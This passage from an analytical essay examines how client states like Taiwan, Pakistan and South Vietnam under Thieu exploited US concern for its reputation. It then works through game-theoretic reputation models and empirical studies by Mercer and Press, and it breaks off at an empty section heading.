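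This is good evidence that concern for reputation kept the arms flowing, but weaker evidence that Taiwan's complaints created the concern. To show that Taiwan invoked Europe, Spindel cites a "Vice Premier Teng", who told Kissinger in October 1975 that European visitors doubted America would defend them. Teng was almost certainly Deng Xiaoping, who was vice premier in Beijing and met Kissinger there that month, so the warning probably came from Taiwan's enemy. Soon afterwards a State Department paper said that Washington should not appear to Japan and Western Europe to be downgrading its commitments, but American officials could have worried about that without Taiwan raising it.

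The United States also had other motives for arming Taiwan. In October 1972 it was asking Taiwan for aircraft to send to South Vietnam, so the F-5E approval two months later may have been partly in return for them. Sales rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, but inflation accounts for most of that increase. Because Taiwan had many friends in Congress, the promise of further arms was written into the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. Taiwan still lost what it most wanted to keep when the United States recognised Beijing in 1979 and ended the defence treaty.

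Pakistan had less success. In October 1955 Ayub Khan, the army chief who later became president, told an American official that he could not trust the Americans' word. He said the king of Saudi Arabia had told him the same thing, and warned that people in the region thought America was treating Pakistan opportunistically. The State Department worried about the effect on other Middle Eastern countries. But the jets and tanks Pakistan received in 1958 were already on the delivery schedule when Ayub complained.

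He later turned to threats. He told *Le Monde* in 1959 that Pakistan would look elsewhere for weapons if the Americans did not send more. In 1963 his government signed trade, border and aviation agreements with China. Pakistan got the F-104 in 1961, after asking seven times. Washington stopped sending it arms in 1965, when Pakistan fought India over Kashmir.

Spindel concludes that Pakistan failed because it could not credibly pose as a loyal ally. A client that advertises its other potential patrons undercuts its claim of betrayal. But Pakistan, unlike Taiwan, had also just fought a war against a country that the Americans wanted as a friend, and this alone could explain the embargo. With only two cases, it is hard to tell how much loyalty mattered.

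### Thieu refuses to sign

President Nguyen Van Thieu of South Vietnam tried to use American support to resist a peace agreement that Washington had negotiated. Kissinger and the North Vietnamese negotiator Le Duc Tho agreed on terms in Paris between 8 and 11 October 1972. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the American documents, the terms were a ceasefire in place, the departure of American forces within 60 days, and the release of prisoners by both sides. A three-part National Council of Saigon, the southern communists and neutrals would organise elections. Hanoi had dropped its demand that Washington help remove Thieu.

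Nixon approved the terms and sent Kissinger to Saigon to seek Thieu's consent. Thieu objected that the ceasefire would leave 140,000 to 300,000 North Vietnamese troops in the South. He also thought the Council would turn into a coalition government, and that the agreement treated the southern communists' Provisional Revolutionary Government (PRG) as sovereign over the land it held. His officials asked Kissinger for 23 changes, and later for 69, according to Kissinger's memoirs in Time.

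On the morning of 22 October, Thieu put the choice to Kissinger almost exactly as a client should under the model. *Backchannel Message From the Ambassador to Vietnam (Bunker)* reports him as saying that for South Vietnam the issue was life and death, while for the United States it was "to support President Thieu or to abandon him". He added that his constitution required the National Assembly to approve any settlement, and that he did not know how to get its consent if the northern troops stayed. Kissinger answered that the South's forces outnumbered them by at least 11 to 2, and that Congress would certainly cut off aid if the terms became public and Saigon had rejected them.

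Kissinger left that meeting thinking he had made a breakthrough, but Thieu rejected the agreement later that day. HISTORY.com's *South Vietnamese President Thieu turns down peace proposal* (2009) recounts that Thieu accused the Americans of conspiring against him with China and the Soviet Union, and that Kissinger cabled home that Thieu's terms "verge on insanity". After Hanoi published the draft on 26 October, Thieu publicly denounced it as a sell-out, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Early peace hopes fade*.

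Thieu had already received a great deal of equipment. Kissinger reminded him on 22 October that the Americans had gone to Iran, South Korea and Taiwan for planes. This was part of Enhance Plus, a rush to deliver aircraft and army equipment before a ceasefire limited Saigon to replacing what it lost. The deliveries strengthened Thieu and may have been meant to reduce his opposition. But the Americans had arranged many of them before he refused, so he did not win those by refusing.

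### Promises and threats

Nixon won re-election on 7 November and wrote to Thieu the next day. In his letters (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *Vietnam* folder), he called Thieu's public attacks unfair and "highly embarrassing to me", offered a meeting soon after the signing, and promised to seek several changes to the agreement. On 14 November he gave his "absolute assurance" that he intended to take "swift and severe retaliatory action" if Hanoi broke the agreement. He told Thieu that what the agreement said about northern troops mattered far less than what the two of them would do if the North attacked again.

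Kissinger then took all 69 points to Paris. Hanoi responded by reopening points of its own, and by mid-December the talks had collapsed. Nixon ordered eleven days of heavy bombing around Hanoi and Haiphong, in which the United States lost fifteen B-52 bombers. John Negroponte, one of Kissinger's aides, said they were bombing the North Vietnamese "to force them to accept our concessions". Thieu's refusal was one cause of the bombing, because it had helped to reopen an agreement that both Washington and Hanoi had been ready to sign.

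By then Nixon was threatening to go ahead without his client if necessary. On 17 December he wrote that Thieu must say whether he wanted Washington to seek a settlement "which serves U.S. interests alone". General Alexander Haig delivered the letter but was not there to negotiate. Thieu told him that he was being asked to sign a treaty to keep American support rather than to secure peace.

Thieu still held out for a month. In *Letter from President Nixon to President Nguyen Van Thieu*, dated 5 January 1973, Nixon promised to "respond with full force" to violations of the agreement if Thieu went along with it. He was more pointed in a letter that Haig delivered on 16 January, warning that if he had to initial the agreement alone, he would explain publicly that Saigon had obstructed peace, according to Time's *White House Years*.

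That threat undermined Thieu's leverage, because R would fall if the world blamed him for the break. McNaughton had planned to blame Saigon in much the same way eight years earlier, and Thieu had made the plan easier by quarrelling in public.

Nixon also made the public pledges conditional. He offered to send Vice President Spiro Agnew to Saigon and to receive Thieu in California, and to repeat his guarantees publicly both times. But on 20 January, in a letter Kissinger sent as a second *Backchannel Message*, Nixon demanded an answer by noon the next day. If Thieu missed the deadline, Nixon would leave the assurances out of his speech to the nation, because they would no longer seem voluntary. Even Senators Barry Goldwater and John Stennis, who had long supported South Vietnam, now said publicly that aid could not continue if Saigon rejected reasonable terms.

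Thieu gave in on 21 January. Kissinger and Le Duc Tho initialled the agreement two days later, and the foreign ministers signed it on 27 January.

### What Thieu's refusal won

Kissinger, in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, transmitted a letter in which Nixon listed the improvements he had obtained for Saigon. The main ones bear on Thieu's demands as follows:

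| Thieu's concern | Result in January 1973 |
|---|---|
| Northern troops in the South | No clause requires them to leave. Both sides are to reduce their forces "as soon as possible" |
| Recognition of the PRG | The text that Saigon signs does not mention it |
| The National Council | The phrase "administrative structure" disappears, and the Council loses its role in keeping the ceasefire |
| The demilitarized zone | North Vietnam must respect it |
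| Replacement of weapons | Saigon may replace destroyed and used-up equipment as well as damaged and worn-out equipment |

Nixon was trying to sell the agreement, so he had good reason to make the list look long. The Office of the Historian judges that the final text was remarkably similar to the October draft. Thieu gained three months, some better wording and a series of written promises, but he did not get North Vietnamese troops out of the South.

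Nixon's promises to South Vietnam lasted about as long as he was able to keep them. In the summer of 1973 Congress banned further American combat in Indochina, and Nixon resigned a year later. When North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975, President Ford asked for $722 million in emergency military aid, but Congress did not provide it. On 9 April, three weeks before Saigon fell, the White House acknowledged Nixon's assurances but said that the 1973 law had ruled out a military response.

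Thieu had focused his efforts on Nixon, but Congress controlled the money. He seems to have understood this by December 1972. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records his plan to avoid a public confrontation with Washington and have his National Assembly appeal to Congress for aid. The letters he obtained were private, and a private promise puts little of a patron's reputation at stake. According to the 1975 statement, Nixon had said much the same in public, but his public statements did not bind Congress either.

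### How much of this was reputation?

Nixon believed that commitments were connected. When he sent troops into Cambodia in April 1970, he warned that free nations would be in danger if America acted like "a pitiful, helpless giant". A president with this belief should be reluctant to sign a settlement without the consent of an ally for whom tens of thousands of Americans have died. That may be why he spent three months on Thieu's objections to the October terms, which he already considered good enough.

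But Washington had other reasons to humour Thieu. Nixon thought him the only person capable of leading South Vietnam, and Kissinger told Saigon's ambassador the same, as another *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian shows. If Washington wanted South Vietnam to survive the American departure, pushing its president aside would have defeated that aim. In the model, this consideration belongs to v, and it would have given Thieu some leverage even if no other country had been watching.

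The American election may have helped him too. Kissinger conceded in his memoirs that an agreement might worry conservative supporters, and a public break with Saigon in October would have worried them more. But Nixon had already won when he sent the 69 points to Paris, so the election cannot explain that concession.

American domestic politics explains more of the ending. In late November the Americans warned Thieu that the new Congress would not support their policy if Saigon looked like the main obstacle to peace. In early January, according to EBSCO, House Democrats and then Senate Democrats voted in caucus to cut off funds for the war. Standing by Thieu had become very difficult, and perhaps impossible. A client loses its leverage when c rises above v + R, even if the patron fears for its reputation as much as before.

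In his letters to Thieu, Nixon emphasized Congress and American opinion and gave little sign of worrying about other allies. This is weak evidence that he did not worry about them, because a patron that fears for its reputation would be foolish to tell the client.

Nobody knows whether Nixon would have gone ahead without Thieu. Kissinger advised Nixon in January that the only way to bring Thieu round was to tell him flatly that the United States would. The Office of the Historian's *Settlement Accomplished* also records Kissinger's point that, if Thieu balked at the initialling, there would still be three or four days to put pressure on him before the signing. So the Americans expected to go on pressing him, and Thieu might have won a little more by waiting, but he had much more to lose than Nixon if he was wrong.

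Syngman Rhee of South Korea had done better in 1953. He opposed the armistice the Americans were negotiating, and in June he let some 27,000 prisoners of war escape to disrupt it. To stop him from obstructing the truce, Washington promised him a defence treaty, economic aid and a larger army. Rhee had shown that he could wreck the agreement himself, which is a stronger position than hoping the patron will be too embarrassed to sign it. He also had less to fear from the terms, which did not leave an enemy army scattered through his territory.

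### Wars and smaller favours

Clients seem rarely to have exploited American fears to draw the United States into war. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) reviewed America's military conflicts since 1945 and found only five that it may have entered because of an alliance and might otherwise have avoided: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s. He considered even these doubtful, because in each the United States had its own reasons to act.

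Beckley argues that a superpower with many allies can usually protect itself. It can write loopholes into its treaties, sidestep commitments that become too dangerous, play one ally's demands off against another's, and restrain allies that want to fight. In a later article, he wrote that Americans blame their military misadventures on allies when the blame "lies at home". Brands and Feaver (2017) likewise argue that critics often overstate the costs and risks of America's alliances.

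An obvious objection is that Vietnam was one of the five. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's remark that "except for Vietnam" is a pretty big exception. A count of conflicts gives Vietnam, which killed some 58,000 Americans, the same weight as the crisis of 1995–96, in which the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan but there was no fighting. Entanglement could therefore be rare and still account for much of the harm alliances have done.

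Beckley's count also leaves out most of what clients ask for, such as Taiwan's fighter jets. It would not include Thieu's 69 points either, since the United States was already in that war and trying to get out. Being drawn into a war is only one kind of concession, and usually the greatest burden on the patron. If the ceiling is 7, a patron will refuse to fight a war with a burden of 50 but may well hand over jets with a burden of 2. A patron with a moderate fear for its reputation would therefore probably fight few wars for its clients but grant them many smaller favours.

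Small favours are weak evidence of reputational leverage, because a patron with almost no fear for its reputation might grant them for many other reasons. An essay published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, criticises permanent commitments for encouraging allies to spend too little on their own defence. That is a real drawback, but allies can underspend whenever they expect protection, even if the patron would protect them purely out of self-interest. The best evidence for reputational leverage comes from cases like Taiwan's in the 1970s, where the patron's officials said in private that they didn't need the client and that helping it hurt them.

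From the start, the United States bargained over its pledge to defend Taiwan. When it signed the defence treaty in December 1954, it also exchanged notes under which Taiwan would use force only by joint agreement, except in emergency self-defence. Taiwan got a public promise that the United States would be embarrassed to break, and in return gave up much of its freedom to start a war in which it might invoke that promise.

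## When a reputation for standing firm is worth its price

In the bargaining model, the reputation cost R was whatever the patron's leaders feared it was. Game theorists have calculated what R would be if everyone reasoned carefully, and it is zero in the simplest case.

### The chain-store paradox

In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974, published as a journal article in 1978), the economist Reinhard Selten reached this result with a story about shops. A chain has a branch in each of twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

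Backward induction implies that the chain will never start a price war, even though one or two early on would seem an obvious way to frighten off the remaining rivals. In the twentieth town, no rivals are left to frighten, so the chain will share the market, and the rival, knowing this, will enter. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain will share the market in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first. The chain ends up with 40, when it could have had nearly 100 if its rivals had feared it.

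For a patron, the towns are clients and the rivals are adversaries. A patron with twenty clients, none worth fighting for on its own, would give up all twenty, and giving up any one of them would do no extra damage to its position elsewhere. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out how extreme this result is, since even if the chain had fought all nineteen earlier rivals, the twentieth would still be certain that the chain was about to share the market.

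Selten called this result a paradox because he could find no fault in the reasoning but still expected well-informed players to ignore it. He also warned readers not to treat the story as a model of a real situation. Unlike his players, governments don't know which crisis will be the last, and they are rarely certain what another government would fight for.

### Two rounds with a doubtful patron

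Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept Selten's known last round but made the rivals unsure of the chain's motives. The rivals think there is some chance, perhaps very small, that the chain prefers a price war to sharing the market. Milgrom and Roberts, in the same journal issue, let the rivals suspect that the chain follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone. In both models, a chain that dislikes price wars can now gain by acting as if it didn't.

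Suppose a patron has two clients of no value in themselves, and an adversary may challenge the patron over each in turn. The adversary gains 1 from a challenge if the patron concedes and loses 1 if the patron resists. If it stays out, it gets 0. If the adversary expects resistance with probability r, its expected payoff from a challenge is (1 − r) − r, or 1 − 2r. It therefore stays out if r is more than one half and is indifferent if r is exactly one half.

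The patron may be resolute, in which case it always resists, or irresolute. Only the patron knows which kind it is. An irresolute patron's payoff is −1 if it resists, 0 if it concedes, and 2 if it is not challenged.

In round two, an irresolute patron concedes if challenged, because resisting would give it −1 instead of 0 and there is no later challenger to impress. Only a resolute patron resists, so the challenger stays out if it thinks the patron is more than 50 percent likely to be resolute.

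Suppose that before round one everyone puts this probability at 0.6. If an irresolute patron is challenged and concedes, it reveals that it is irresolute, the next adversary challenges it too, and it gets a total of 0. If it resists, the next adversary still puts the probability at 0.6 and stays out, so the patron gets −1 + 2 = 1. An irresolute patron therefore always resists in round one.

Observers learn nothing from this resistance, since either kind of patron would have resisted, but they would have learned a great deal from a concession. Evidence that adversaries think no better of a patron after it stands firm therefore does not show that its fear of backing down was unfounded.

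Now suppose the initial belief that the patron is resolute is only 0.2. If an irresolute patron always resisted in round one, the next adversary would still hold that belief at 0.2 and would challenge, so the patron would lose 1 and gain nothing. But if an irresolute patron never resisted, anyone who saw resistance would conclude that the patron was resolute. An irresolute patron would then want to resist, because it could get −1 + 2 = 1 by doing so. Neither policy can last once adversaries expect it, so an irresolute patron has to resist some of the time.

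Let x be the probability that an irresolute patron resists. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees resistance should believe that the patron is resolute with probability

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8x)

For the next challenger to be unsure what to do, this has to equal 0.5. Then 0.2 + 0.8x = 0.4, and x = 0.25. The same result is easier to see if we imagine 100 patrons:

| | Resist in round one | Concede in round one |
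|---|---|---|
| 20 resolute patrons | 20 | 0 |
| 80 irresolute patrons | 20 | 60 |

Half of the 40 patrons that resist are resolute, so the observer's belief that a patron who resists is resolute rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The next challenger then stays out half the time. Resisting is therefore worth −1 + ½ × 2 = 0 to an irresolute patron, the same as conceding, so it is willing to do either.

In this example, R is how much conceding changes the patron's payoff in round two. It is 2 when the initial belief is 0.6 and 1 when the initial belief is 0.2. In round two, R is always 0. So a client has the most reputational leverage over a patron that others already take seriously and that has more challenges ahead.

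### Why a small doubt can be enough

With a belief of 0.2, the round-one adversary expects a 40% chance of resistance, so it challenges. If its belief were above 0.25, it would expect resistance more than half the time and stay out. With only one round, its belief would have to be above 0.5 to deter it.

To deter adversaries, the patron needs them to see some chance that it likes to fight, and each extra round remaining halves the chance needed. With three rounds left, a probability of 0.125 is enough, and with ten left, about 0.001. Kreps and Wilson conclude that if adversaries see even one chance in a thousand that the patron likes to fight, and more than ten rounds remain, they will leave it alone, because even an irresolute patron would certainly resist.

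The patron may not have to fight often to get this benefit. Milgrom and Roberts consider a firm whose potential rivals could all earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as they would by entering its market unopposed. If the rivals initially see about a one in a thousand chance that the firm always fights, a firm that does will face at most four of them, however many there are. If they see a one in a million chance, it will face at most nine.

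The adversaries don't have to be in doubt themselves, either. Milgrom and Roberts give an example in which the firm and its next challenger both know that the firm would rather share, and each knows that the other knows. The firm still fights, because it can't tell whether a later challenger knows. In the same way, a patron might defend a client against an adversary that knows the patron would rather not fight, in order to deter others that may not know.

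These striking results depend on an unusually fragile reputation. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single concession proves that the patron is irresolute, and nothing it does afterwards can change anyone's mind. They admit that this fragility is partly why the reputation is so valuable. If real reputations worked this way, everyone would have concluded long ago that the United States was irresolute. Its R would have fallen to zero, and later clients could not have appealed to its reputation.

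More realistically, even a resolute patron sometimes gives up a client, perhaps because the client is corrupt or the war is unwinnable. Suppose observers start with a belief of 0.7 that the patron is resolute, and think a resolute patron would drop a client like this one half the time, while an irresolute one always would. After seeing the patron leave, they should believe it is resolute with probability 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.3), or about 0.54. That is still enough to deter the next challenger, so R is zero again. McNaughton was hoping for this result when he planned to present South Vietnam as a hopeless special case.

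The size of R therefore depends on which kinds of patron the observers consider possible. Observers who wonder whether the patron fights for everyone or for no one will learn a lot when it drops a client, but those who wonder whether it honours its treaties will learn little if that client never had one. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing what observers are unsure about at the start, and they say that game theory can't help with that choice. So their work shows that a patron's fear for its reputation can be rational, but not how often it is.

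### How much future a reputation needs

When there is no known last round, it's possible to write down directly what a reputation has to earn. Let g be what the patron gains in each later period because others expect it to stand firm. Let d be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one, a number between 0 and 1. It is lower if the leaders are impatient, or if they think the patron's other relationships may not last. The future gains are then worth

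dg + d²g + d³g + … = d/(1 − d) × g

If a patron would lose all of this by conceding, R equals the full amount. If the client has no value in itself and standing firm now means losing c, standing firm is worthwhile when d/(1 − d) × g is greater than c.

Suppose a patron loses 5 by standing by a client now (c = 5) and gains 1 a year from the reputation this earns, starting next year (g = 1). Let d be the value of a gain next year as a fraction of the same gain today. If d is 0.5, the future gains are worth 1 in total, and the patron should drop the client. If d is 0.9, they are worth 9, and it should stand by the client. A leader with the same d of 0.9 who expects to leave office in three years, and doesn't care what happens after that, would count only 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.4. It would take eight years of gains to make up for the loss of 5.

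In the two-round example, resisting lowered the patron's payoff by 1 and each unchallenged round raised it by 2, so the condition holds only if d is above one third. Kreps and Wilson found the same threshold for their game with a known end. If d is below that threshold, an irresolute patron gives in at the first challenge, however many rounds are left.

The condition applies to a cost that the patron bears once, such as sending aircraft carriers towards Taiwan in 1996. The Vietnam War imposed costs on the United States every year. If the patron has to bear c in every period to keep its reputation, the whole stream of costs has to be less than the whole stream of gains, and the condition becomes dg > c. With c = 5 and d = 0.9, g would have to be more than 5.5, compared with just over 0.55 for a one-time cost. Concern for reputation can therefore justify a costly stand in one crisis much more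 easily than an open-ended subsidy, and a client that needs permanent support has a weaker case than one that needs rescuing once.

Even when the condition holds, reasonable players might not stand firm. Milgrom and Roberts show that when the game has no end, there is also an equilibrium in which every rival enters and the firm never fights. If adversaries will challenge the patron whatever it did last time, g is zero.

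In some of the countless stable patterns in between, the firm gives way at regular intervals, as everyone expects, and its reputation elsewhere doesn't suffer. Observers may likewise come to treat certain clients as exceptions, so that yielding to them doesn't hurt the patron's reputation. A patron has an interest in encouraging this view before a crisis, while a client seen as an exception has reason to change it.

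### Resolve that lasts from one case to the next

A patron has good reason to fear for its reputation only if four conditions hold. Others have to see what it does and be unsure what kind of patron it is. Its resolve in one case has to carry over to the next, and there have to be enough later cases to make the reputation worth having.

A patron can sometimes avoid damage to its reputation by hiding a concession. In 1962 President Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, but he insisted that the Soviets keep that part of the deal secret. He didn't want NATO allies to think he had traded away one ally's weapons for America's safety.

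Critics of the domino theory most often dispute the condition of carry-over, that a patron's resolve in one case carries over to the next. Suppose this happens with probability k, and that otherwise the next case is so different that observers return to their initial belief. If they initially thought the patron resolute with probability 0.6, and it then shows itself irresolute by conceding, they will expect it to be resolute in the next case with probability 0.6 × (1 − k). With k = 0.1 this is 0.54, which is still enough to deter the next challenger, so the concession does the patron no harm in that case.

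Low carry-over also makes it pointless to stand firm to improve a poor reputation. If the initial belief is 0.2 and k is again 0.1, even a patron that proved its resolve beyond doubt would raise the next observer's belief only to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is too low to deter a challenge.

In both cases R is exactly zero because the adversary has a sharp threshold. If adversaries differ in boldness, R shrinks gradually. Suppose the chance that the next adversary stays out equals its belief that the patron is resolute. Standing firm rather than conceding can then raise that chance by at most k, and since an unchallenged round is worth 2, R is at most 2k. With k = 0.1, that is 0.2, far less than the 1 the patron loses by standing firm. The patron has a reason to resist only if k is above 0.5.

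Anne Sartori's *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (2016) analyses carry-over in more detail. In her model, an adversary and a defender have two successive disputes. In each, the adversary makes an offer and the defender either accepts it or fights.

Suppose each dispute is over something worth 10. An irresolute defender would accept 2 rather than fight, while a resolute one would hold out for 7. If the adversary offers 7, it keeps 3 for certain. If it offers 2, it keeps 8 when the defender is irresolute and gets nothing when the defender is resolute and fights. So it offers 7 only if it thinks the defender is at least 62.5 percent likely to be resolute. If it saw this defender reject a low offer and fight last time, it knows the defender was resolute then. It will offer 7 now only if resolve has at least a 62.5 percent chance of lasting from one dispute to the next.

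Sartori finds that reputations are most likely to form when resolve is moderately persistent. They need some minimum persistence, but beyond it they become less likely to form as resolve becomes more lasting. An irresolute defender that expects to be irresolute next time too has a lot to gain from looking tough now, so it will turn down a low offer unless the adversary improves it. At some point the adversary would rather make an offer that any defender would accept, and then nobody learns whether the defender is resolute.

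Sartori examines Schelling's case for the Korean War and concludes that the Soviets could have learned little about American resolve in Europe by watching Americans fight in Korea if both sides expected a later European crisis with much higher stakes. Even an irresolute United States would then have had good reason to fight in Korea, to protect itself when that crisis came. This is a good objection to the claim that the war earned the United States a reputation for resolve. But staying out could still have been harmful, because the Soviets could have learned a great deal from a retreat that even an irresolute patron had reason to avoid.

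Sartori also finds that reputations form more easily when the same two states expect to meet again, because the adversary can then use what it learns. *Selling Schelling Short* (2015) makes a similar point about Schelling, arguing that critics have misread many of his strongest statements as claims about every crisis, when they were about the Soviet Union and the United States, which confronted each other repeatedly. On this view, a client threatened by its patron's main rival has a better reputational argument than one threatened by a local enemy that the patron will never meet again.

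### Clients can be the challengers

So far the challengers have been the patron's enemies, but a client that asks for more also tests its patron. In *Reputation and Hegemonic Stability*, Alt, Calvert and Humes (1988) use a reputation model to study relations between a dominant state and smaller ones. They apply it to hegemonic stability theory, the idea that international cooperation depends on a single dominant power. Some versions describe a benevolent power that pays for benefits everyone enjoys, and others a coercive one that makes the rest contribute. Alt and colleagues argue that both can be understood through reputation.

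As Sartori describes their model, chance decides each time whether the dominant state is tough, with the same odds whatever it did before. Smaller states can therefore learn how often it tends to be tough, but they can't treat one lenient decision as proof that it will always give way. This seems closer to a real patron, whose willingness to punish an ally varies with its budget and its other troubles.

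In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) cite earlier work by the same three political scientists on OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Its largest producer, Saudi Arabia, had a problem of this kind. In the early 1980s, it cut its own output to hold up the price of oil while other members exceeded their quotas. In late 1985 it began to pump much more and the price collapsed, which hurt the others badly. This gave any member that had taken Saudi patience for granted a reason to reconsider that assumption.

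A patron with many clients has a similar reason to refuse them. Suppose it would concede up to 7 to keep a client, and the client asks for jets, a concession of 2. If five other clients hear about the jets and each extracts a concession of 1, the total is 7, the most the patron would accept. A sixth would raise the total to 8, so the patron should refuse the jets. Concern for reputation therefore makes a patron reluctant to be seen giving in to a client as well as reluctant to abandon one. A client can reduce the patron's reluctance to give in by complaining in public but accepting its reward quietly, as long as it doesn't need the reward to be a public commitment.

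Clients have reputations too. Kreps and Wilson also study a repeated game in which each side is unsure about the other. Both may then hold out despite considerable losses, like drivers in a game of chicken, each hoping the other is about to give in. When only one side expects to return many times, the other has little reason to pretend to be tougher than it is. A client that bargains with its patron every year has more to gain by being stubborn than one that will need help only once.

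### A reputation for honesty

All of these models concern what a patron does when challenged. An earlier article, *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002), considers what states say. In its model, a government can claim to care about any dispute without immediate penalty. Other governments can still learn from the claim, because a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate for a while afterwards and is less likely to get what it wants.

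Suppose a successful bluff is worth 2 and succeeds half the time, for an expected gain of 1. If the other side calls the bluff, nobody believes the state for the next five rounds, and it loses 1 in each. With d = 0.9, those losses are worth about 3.7 today, so a 50 percent chance of them is an expected loss of about 1.8. Because this exceeds the expected gain, the state does better to admit that it doesn't care enough to fight. It loses this dispute but can still convince others when it does care.

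A patron can sometimes protect its important promises by admitting that its interest elsewhere is weak, which reverses the usual advice about credibility. If it declares a client vital and then leaves, its other allies will see that it was bluffing, but they can't accuse it of that if it never claimed it would fight. It has to admit its weak interest early, because an admission after years of pledges is hard to distinguish from a broken promise.

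A patron that is candid about the limits of its commitment can endanger its client. Critics accused Acheson of inviting the invasion of South Korea by leaving it outside the American defence perimeter. A patron that wouldn't fight for a client may reasonably prefer to keep an adversary guessing, if the adversary is unlikely to discover the truth. The choice depends on how much the client is worth to the patron, how likely the adversary is to test the bluff, and how much the patron needs to be believed elsewhere.

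A client with a clear public treaty can more easily press a patron that cares about its honesty, because it can accuse the patron of lying even if the patron no longer has any interest in defending it. A client without any promise can't make that accusation, however much it talks about American resolve, so it finds such a patron harder to press. Taiwan had a clear public treaty, but the United States could end it without breaking its word by giving the year's notice that the text required.

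## Whether adversaries judge resolve by past conduct

Game theory can show when an adversary ought to learn from a patron's retreat, but not whether real adversaries do. In the 1990s and 2000s, the political scientists Jonathan Mercer, Ted Hopf and Daryl Press searched the historical record for evidence that they do and reported finding very little. Harvey and Mitton (2015), in *Fighting for Credibility*, recount that when President Obama was considering air strikes on Syria in 2013, commentators relied on these findings to argue that backing down would not hurt American credibility. More recent studies have found stronger evidence that adversaries pay attention to past conduct.

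### Character and circumstance

Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) draws on psychological research into whether people attribute an action to the actor's character or to the circumstances. Mercer argues that an action creates a reputation only if observers attribute it to character and use that judgement to predict what the actor will do next.

Which explanation they choose, he argues, depends on what they wanted to happen. They attribute unwelcome behaviour to character and welcome behaviour to circumstance, which gives four predictions:

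| | Stands firm | Backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary** | Unwelcome, so it can gain a reputation for resolve | Welcome, so it rarely gains a reputation for weakness |
| **Ally** | Welcome, so it rarely gains a reputation for resolve | Unwelcome, so it can gain a reputation for weakness |

If Mercer is right, abandoning a client does little harm to a patron's reputation for resolve among its adversaries, who will be pleased and will assume it had no choice. Its other allies may judge it more harshly, so the reputation cost R could still be above zero, although Mercer thought it was a mistake to fight for a reputation.

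He tested the theory on three crises before the First World War. In 1905–06 Germany challenged French plans for Morocco but had to give way at an international conference. In 1908–09 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia. Russia had backed Serbia's protests but gave in under German pressure. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir and eventually settled for part of the French Congo.

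Mercer searched the diplomatic record for how each government explained the others' conduct and whether it relied on that explanation in the next crisis. He found that the explanations mostly followed the observers' wishes. The Germans and Austrians, for example, attributed Russia's retreat in 1909 to the poor state of its army after its defeat by Japan, rather than to a lack of resolve.

But observers can also predict behaviour from circumstances, if they expect those circumstances to last. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that Russia was not yet ready for war, and hoped that it would therefore stay out of a war between Austria and Serbia. He could expect another Russian retreat without thinking the Russians weak-willed. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015) raises this problem and argues that Mercer's cases cannot rule it out.

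It is also hard to predict which behaviour an observer will welcome. A British minister who feared a war over Morocco might have been relieved to see France, Britain's friend, give way. Unless a researcher can establish what the minister wanted independently of how he explained the French retreat, the theory can fit almost any explanation he gave.

Harvey and Mitton object that Mercer tested a crude version of the opposing theory, in which a state's behaviour in the last crisis determines what others expect of it in the next. They know of no prominent deterrence theorist who believes that past behaviour is all that matters. Mercer's finding that past behaviour did not determine expectations in 1911 leaves open whether it influenced them.

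### Hitler, Khrushchev and the balance of power

Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) compares two theories of how leaders judge the credibility of a threat. According to "Past Actions" theory, they look at whether the side making it kept its earlier commitments. According to "Current Calculus" theory, which Press favours, they look at whether that side has the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to want to. To distinguish between the theories, he chose series of crises in which one side repeatedly backed down. Under Past Actions theory, that side's threats should become less believable each time, whereas under Current Calculus theory they could become more believable as it grew stronger.

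In the 1930s Britain and France let Hitler send troops into the Rhineland and annex Austria, and at Munich they agreed to let him take part of Czechoslovakia. In August 1939, shortly before invading Poland, Hitler told his generals that his enemies were worms and that he had seen them at Munich. Press argues that this remark is weaker evidence for Past Actions theory than it looks, because in the same speech Hitler gave many military reasons for expecting Britain and France to stay out, including their inability to give Poland any direct help. The German generals had also feared a war with Britain and France in 1938, even though neither country had fought over the Rhineland or Austria.

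Press's Cold War cases concern how Western leaders judged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He set another in 1961 and dropped that too. American leaders nevertheless took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers worried that Khrushchev would seize Berlin if they attacked Cuba, even though he had already backed down there twice.

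Press concludes that countries waste the lives and money they spend to preserve a record of keeping commitments. His evidence makes the simplest version of the domino theory hard to believe, since Khrushchev's broken deadlines were recent, public and about Berlin, the city the Americans were worried about. But the broken deadlines show only that Khrushchev's poor record did not outweigh his growing nuclear arsenal. Kennedy may have taken Khrushchev's threats less seriously because of them and still have found the risk of nuclear war frightening enough to take precautions.

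### What Moscow concluded from American setbacks

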